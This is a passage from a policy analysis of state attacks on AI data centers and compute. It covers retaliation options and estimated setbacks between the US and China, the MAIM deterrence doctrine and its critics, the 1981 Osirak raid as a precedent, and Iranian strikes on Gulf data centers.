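The United States has no declared policy on attacks against AI infrastructure, so an attacker would have to guess how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls this a significant gap. It recommends a detailed, mostly classified plan and a short public statement that commits the country to responses such as sanctions without revealing too much.

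Retaliation in kind would hurt China more than the original attack hurt the United States, because China has far fewer chips. American companies probably control about 81 percent of the world's compute, while China has about 10 percent at home and may rent another 6. If China destroyed a tenth of US-controlled compute and the United States then destroyed the same amount in China, each side would lose about 8 percent of the world's compute, which is half of China's total, including what it may rent.

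The table shows how far various losses would set back each country's compute, assuming it doubles every 7 to 9 months. China's compute may well grow more slowly, in which case its setbacks would last longer.

| Event | Share of the country's compute lost | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| China destroys a tenth of US-controlled compute | 10% | 1.1–1.4 months |
| The United States destroys a tenth of the compute China uses | 10% | 1.1–1.4 months |
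| The United States and its partners end China's rentals | 38% | 4.7–6.1 months |
| The United States destroys as much compute in China as it lost | 51% | 7.1–9.2 months |

Bombing mainland China is the least likely of these responses, since China has nuclear weapons. Ending the rentals requires no bombing and is probably the response that should worry Beijing most, although the 6 points are a rough estimate and operators in third countries might not all cooperate. Congress may restrict the rentals anyway, and if Beijing expects that, it has less to lose by attacking. Iran and Russia are already under heavy American sanctions, so new sanctions would have less effect.

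Tighter controls on chip sales would hurt China too, but more slowly. They would give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed home market, which might help them in the long run, but for the next few years Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace the imports. China could withhold rare earths in response, but that would hurt American chipmakers without giving Chinese developers any more compute.

Wider military action is harder to predict. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data center in a third country differs from a cyberattack, but it would also be an attack on that country, which may have its own forces and an American promise of protection. Brookings expects more such promises if important training clusters end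 up abroad. A war would divert money and electricity from AI on both sides. If it spread to Taiwan, neither side would get the chips it needs.

American spending on AI might also rise. A company that lost a tenth of its chips could replace them by buying about 7 percent more than planned over the following year. Because chips are already scarce, some of the extra money would only push up prices. But Washington could free up some chips by stopping sales to China. If China were the attacker, it would lose access to those chips, and American companies could buy them instead.

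Companies could also move capacity home or disperse it, as the Emirates were already planning to do within their own borders. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI resilient enough that an attack wouldn't disrupt its progress. This response would make the next attack less useful, though it wouldn't directly damage the attacker's AI program. A rival that strikes early to gain a month may therefore lose the option of striking later, when a month would be worth more.

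### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage each other's AI projects despite these costs, and that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not propose bombing data centers to get ahead in the ordinary competition between current models.

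They argue that if only one country had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps even neutralizing their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals would therefore see their survival at stake either way and would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that expects this has much less reason to bid for dominance.

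The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from spying and covert interference through cyberattacks to physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree on what each step means, build large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and spare data centers that only run consumer services.

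MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, stresses that the mechanism is different. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project, but the sabotage has to succeed, or at least look likely to.

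**Uncertain red lines.** A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, but AI improves in small steps, so a country can keep advancing without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Rivals may also misjudge the country's progress, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AIs carry out entirely by themselves, unlike today's AI-assisted research. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. They add that vague lines can deter too. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack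 on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken the grid down.

That is a fair answer to the claim that deterrence needs precise lines, but it does less to prevent false alarms. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind gave public accounts, within weeks of each other, that suggested different conclusions about how much AI was speeding up its research. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge that speedup more reliably before its government started a war.

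Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country, because it could rebuild its data centers, train elsewhere or spread the work over many sites. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think this underestimates how exposed AI development is. They argue that frontier work needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in buildings too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that the supply chain for chips is fragile. Protecting all of it would take time and money away from research. They also set a lower bar for success, since the doctrine only has to hold off a destabilizing project for some years while governments work out something better. Their case is strong on the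 supply chain, because stopping Taiwan's shipments would have a far larger effect than destroying any group of buildings. But Mazarr has the stronger case on buildings, since Epoch AI's list of 86 large sites in September covered less than half of the world's AI compute.

**Escalation.** The critics' most serious worry is that sabotage leads to war. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat isn't credible. If they do mean it, each side has to watch the other constantly for the moment to strike. Mazarr quotes an earlier critique in which he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that better computer security could make matters worse, because only missiles would be left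 if cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that without agreed steps and regular communication, frightened governments would attack anyway, with less warning. Their argument is persuasive if governments would attack. But if they mostly wouldn't, a doctrine that leads them to regard a training run as an act of war could create the danger it is meant to manage.

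The critics also question whether the threat would change anyone's behavior. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argues that a country that halts its AI program to avoid an attack loses about as much as if it had been attacked, so it may as well continue and hope no attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a reckless country would have to spend heavily on protection and would probably avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack.

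In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the doctrine into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Together, these estimates imply a probability of about 25 percent that all three premises hold.

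Others give lower odds of war, though they are answering a different question. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND found a low absolute probability of preventive attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. They judged a country more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. In that case, the United States might have more reason to attack than China.

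Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But if an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, were visibly under way, they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

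### Could hitting only the foreign sites be enough?

MAIM requires the ability to stop a particular project. Destroying American compute hosted abroad would leave 80 to 90 percent of the total intact, including all the largest known training sites, so an American developer attempting an intelligence recursion could continue at sites in Texas or Tennessee.

To meet Delaney's threshold of a six-month setback, an attacker would have to destroy about 45 percent of US-controlled compute if the total doubles every 7 months, or 37 percent if it doubles every 9 months. The foreign share is at most about 20 percent, so even destroying every foreign site would fall well short.

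The foreign sites also seem to be the wrong kind of target under MAIM. As far as public evidence shows, they mostly serve customers, and Hendrycks and colleagues would spare data centers that only serve consumers. Stealing a model would fit the doctrine better. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that the gap between countries is what matters, so taking an opponent's weights is arguably sabotage too.

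A strike abroad might still serve as a warning, as an intermediate step in escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early escalation can itself signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. But the strike would also give American companies reason to protect their domestic sites, and unless it came with a clear demand, Washington could easily read it as an ordinary act of war. A cyberattack or a private message would carry less risk.

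The answer would change if a company ran a dangerous project mainly at one foreign site. No company is known to do this, and a developer worried about sabotage would have good reason to avoid it.

### Osirak

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. There is more evidence about the long-term effects of an older attack. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor in Iraq, before it had started operating. The raid took less than two minutes, and politicians have cited it ever since as proof that a small attack can cripple a dangerous program.

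Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* documents that the favorable account of the raid has had prominent supporters. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as many as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued more carefully that the raid only had to delay Iraq until the 1991 Gulf War, because the inspections and sanctions that followed the war kept Iraq from ever getting a bomb.

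Reiter doubts that the reactor would have produced a bomb in time. The CIA estimated that it could make 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2, French experts 4 and Israel 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have had enough after eight months on Israel's estimate and after five years on the CIA's. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years was most likely.

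All of these estimates assume that Iraq could escape detection. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied the fuel, would presumably have stopped deliveries. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could block visits or black out the cameras. Iraq had kept inspectors away for a few months in 1980. Reiter considers the critics' argument unconvincing because Iraq still needed the foreign technicians to run the reactor.

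The second half of the dispute is about how Iraq responded to the raid. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reconstructed Iraq's nuclear program from new Iraqi sources. She found that the raid triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, and forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

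Reiter also thinks the attack may have strengthened Saddam Hussein's commitment, but he differs on the earlier period, reporting that in December 1979, a year and a half before the raid, Saddam ordered Iraqi scientists to build a weapon. Despite this order, The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, summarizing Braut-Hegghammer's research, describes the Iraqi effort before the attack as basically drifting.

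Part of Pollack's argument still holds. The raid permanently ended the reactor project, since France never rebuilt it. If Iraq would have pursued a bomb just as hard without the raid, losing the reactor may have delayed it. But the Israeli planners could not have known that Iraq would invade Kuwait in 1990 and lose the war that followed. Without that war, the larger secret program might well have succeeded. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes from the wider record that strikes may halt a program temporarily, but a country with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts and hiding them.

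When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, it hit Iraq's only route to large amounts of plutonium. American companies have most of their chips at home, so an attack on foreign-hosted compute would probably provoke the United States without causing even the delay that Israel achieved.

An attack might also provoke less expansion than the attack on Saddam's program did, because his program was small and had a lot of room to grow, while American companies are already buying nearly every chip they can. But it could change how the United States organizes the work. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. An attack would strengthen the case for such a program.

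The gain from pooling American compute could easily outweigh the damage from an attack. At the end of 2025, a national project with all the compute of the five leading American developers would have had 3.6 times as much as OpenAI alone, an increase that normally takes 13 to 17 months. Merging five competitors would be slow and probably unpopular, and losing some data centers abroad might not be enough to prompt it. Still, an attacker hoping to gain a month would risk provoking such a merger.

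### The case for an attacker who expects no slowdown

A government that accepts every argument so far might still attack for reasons other than AI progress. A strike abroad is attractive partly because it looks less serious than one on American soil. Delaney expects the fiercest retaliation for physical attacks on US territory. A data center in a third country may have few Americans in it, and its chips may belong to a local company. An American president could condemn the attack and leave the military response to others.

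Attacking foreign-hosted compute would make an enemy of the host country, which may have powerful allies. The Gulf would be an especially odd target for China. According to The Straits Times, the United Arab Emirates had to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips. An attack would remove whatever chance Beijing has of restoring those ties.

The attacker could also want to make data centers expensive to insure and finance. At the 5 percent rate that Gulf insurers reportedly asked after the fighting began, full war coverage for the $30 billion Stargate UAE project would cost $1.5 billion a year. Even at 1 percent, it would cost $300 million. One successful drone strike can therefore impose costs far beyond the damage it does, even if it hits a different building from the one insured.

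However, much of the financial loss from an attack meant to hurt American AI would fall on the host country. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, notes that Gulf governments put up the capital for many of these projects, which limits the American companies' risk. The companies can also build elsewhere. Iran may not have minded, because it was punishing neighbors that host American forces.

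Soliman argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors doubt the Gulf. As evidence, he says Gulf leaders are determined to keep building and cites the investment firm Brookfield, which confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund. He thinks threats often make governments more committed to a strategic industry, as with Taiwan's chipmakers and Ukraine's defense firms.

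"Failed" is too strong, because Iran seems to have made building in the Gulf slower or more expensive without stopping it. That is a reasonable result for an attacker interested in punishment. Soliman was writing in May, partly from conversations with officials who had good reason to sound confident, and he says that some American technology companies were waiting to see what happened. By September the Emirates were planning to break up their largest project.

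Signalling is even easier, because a strike on a famous American company's property gets worldwide attention and shows that the attacker is able and willing to hit such targets. How much it reveals about the attacker's resolve depends on the circumstances. By May 6, according to Soliman's figures, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones during the war. Those launches made Iran's willingness to fight clear without the damage to three data centers, but the data center strikes did show that Iran considered commercial computing a legitimate target.

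The Gulf strikes are a poor guide to what an attack would provoke, because nobody can separate the response to the data center strikes from the response to the other missiles and drones. According to Epoch AI, the two-week ceasefire that the United States and Iran agreed to on April 8 was conditional on the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz.

The strikes are better evidence about the hosts, who chose to protect and disperse their data centers rather than abandon them. But the war did other damage that could explain why investors and insurers became cautious. Iran probably faced few additional consequences for striking data centers because it was already at war, whereas a country that struck them in peacetime would be starting a war.
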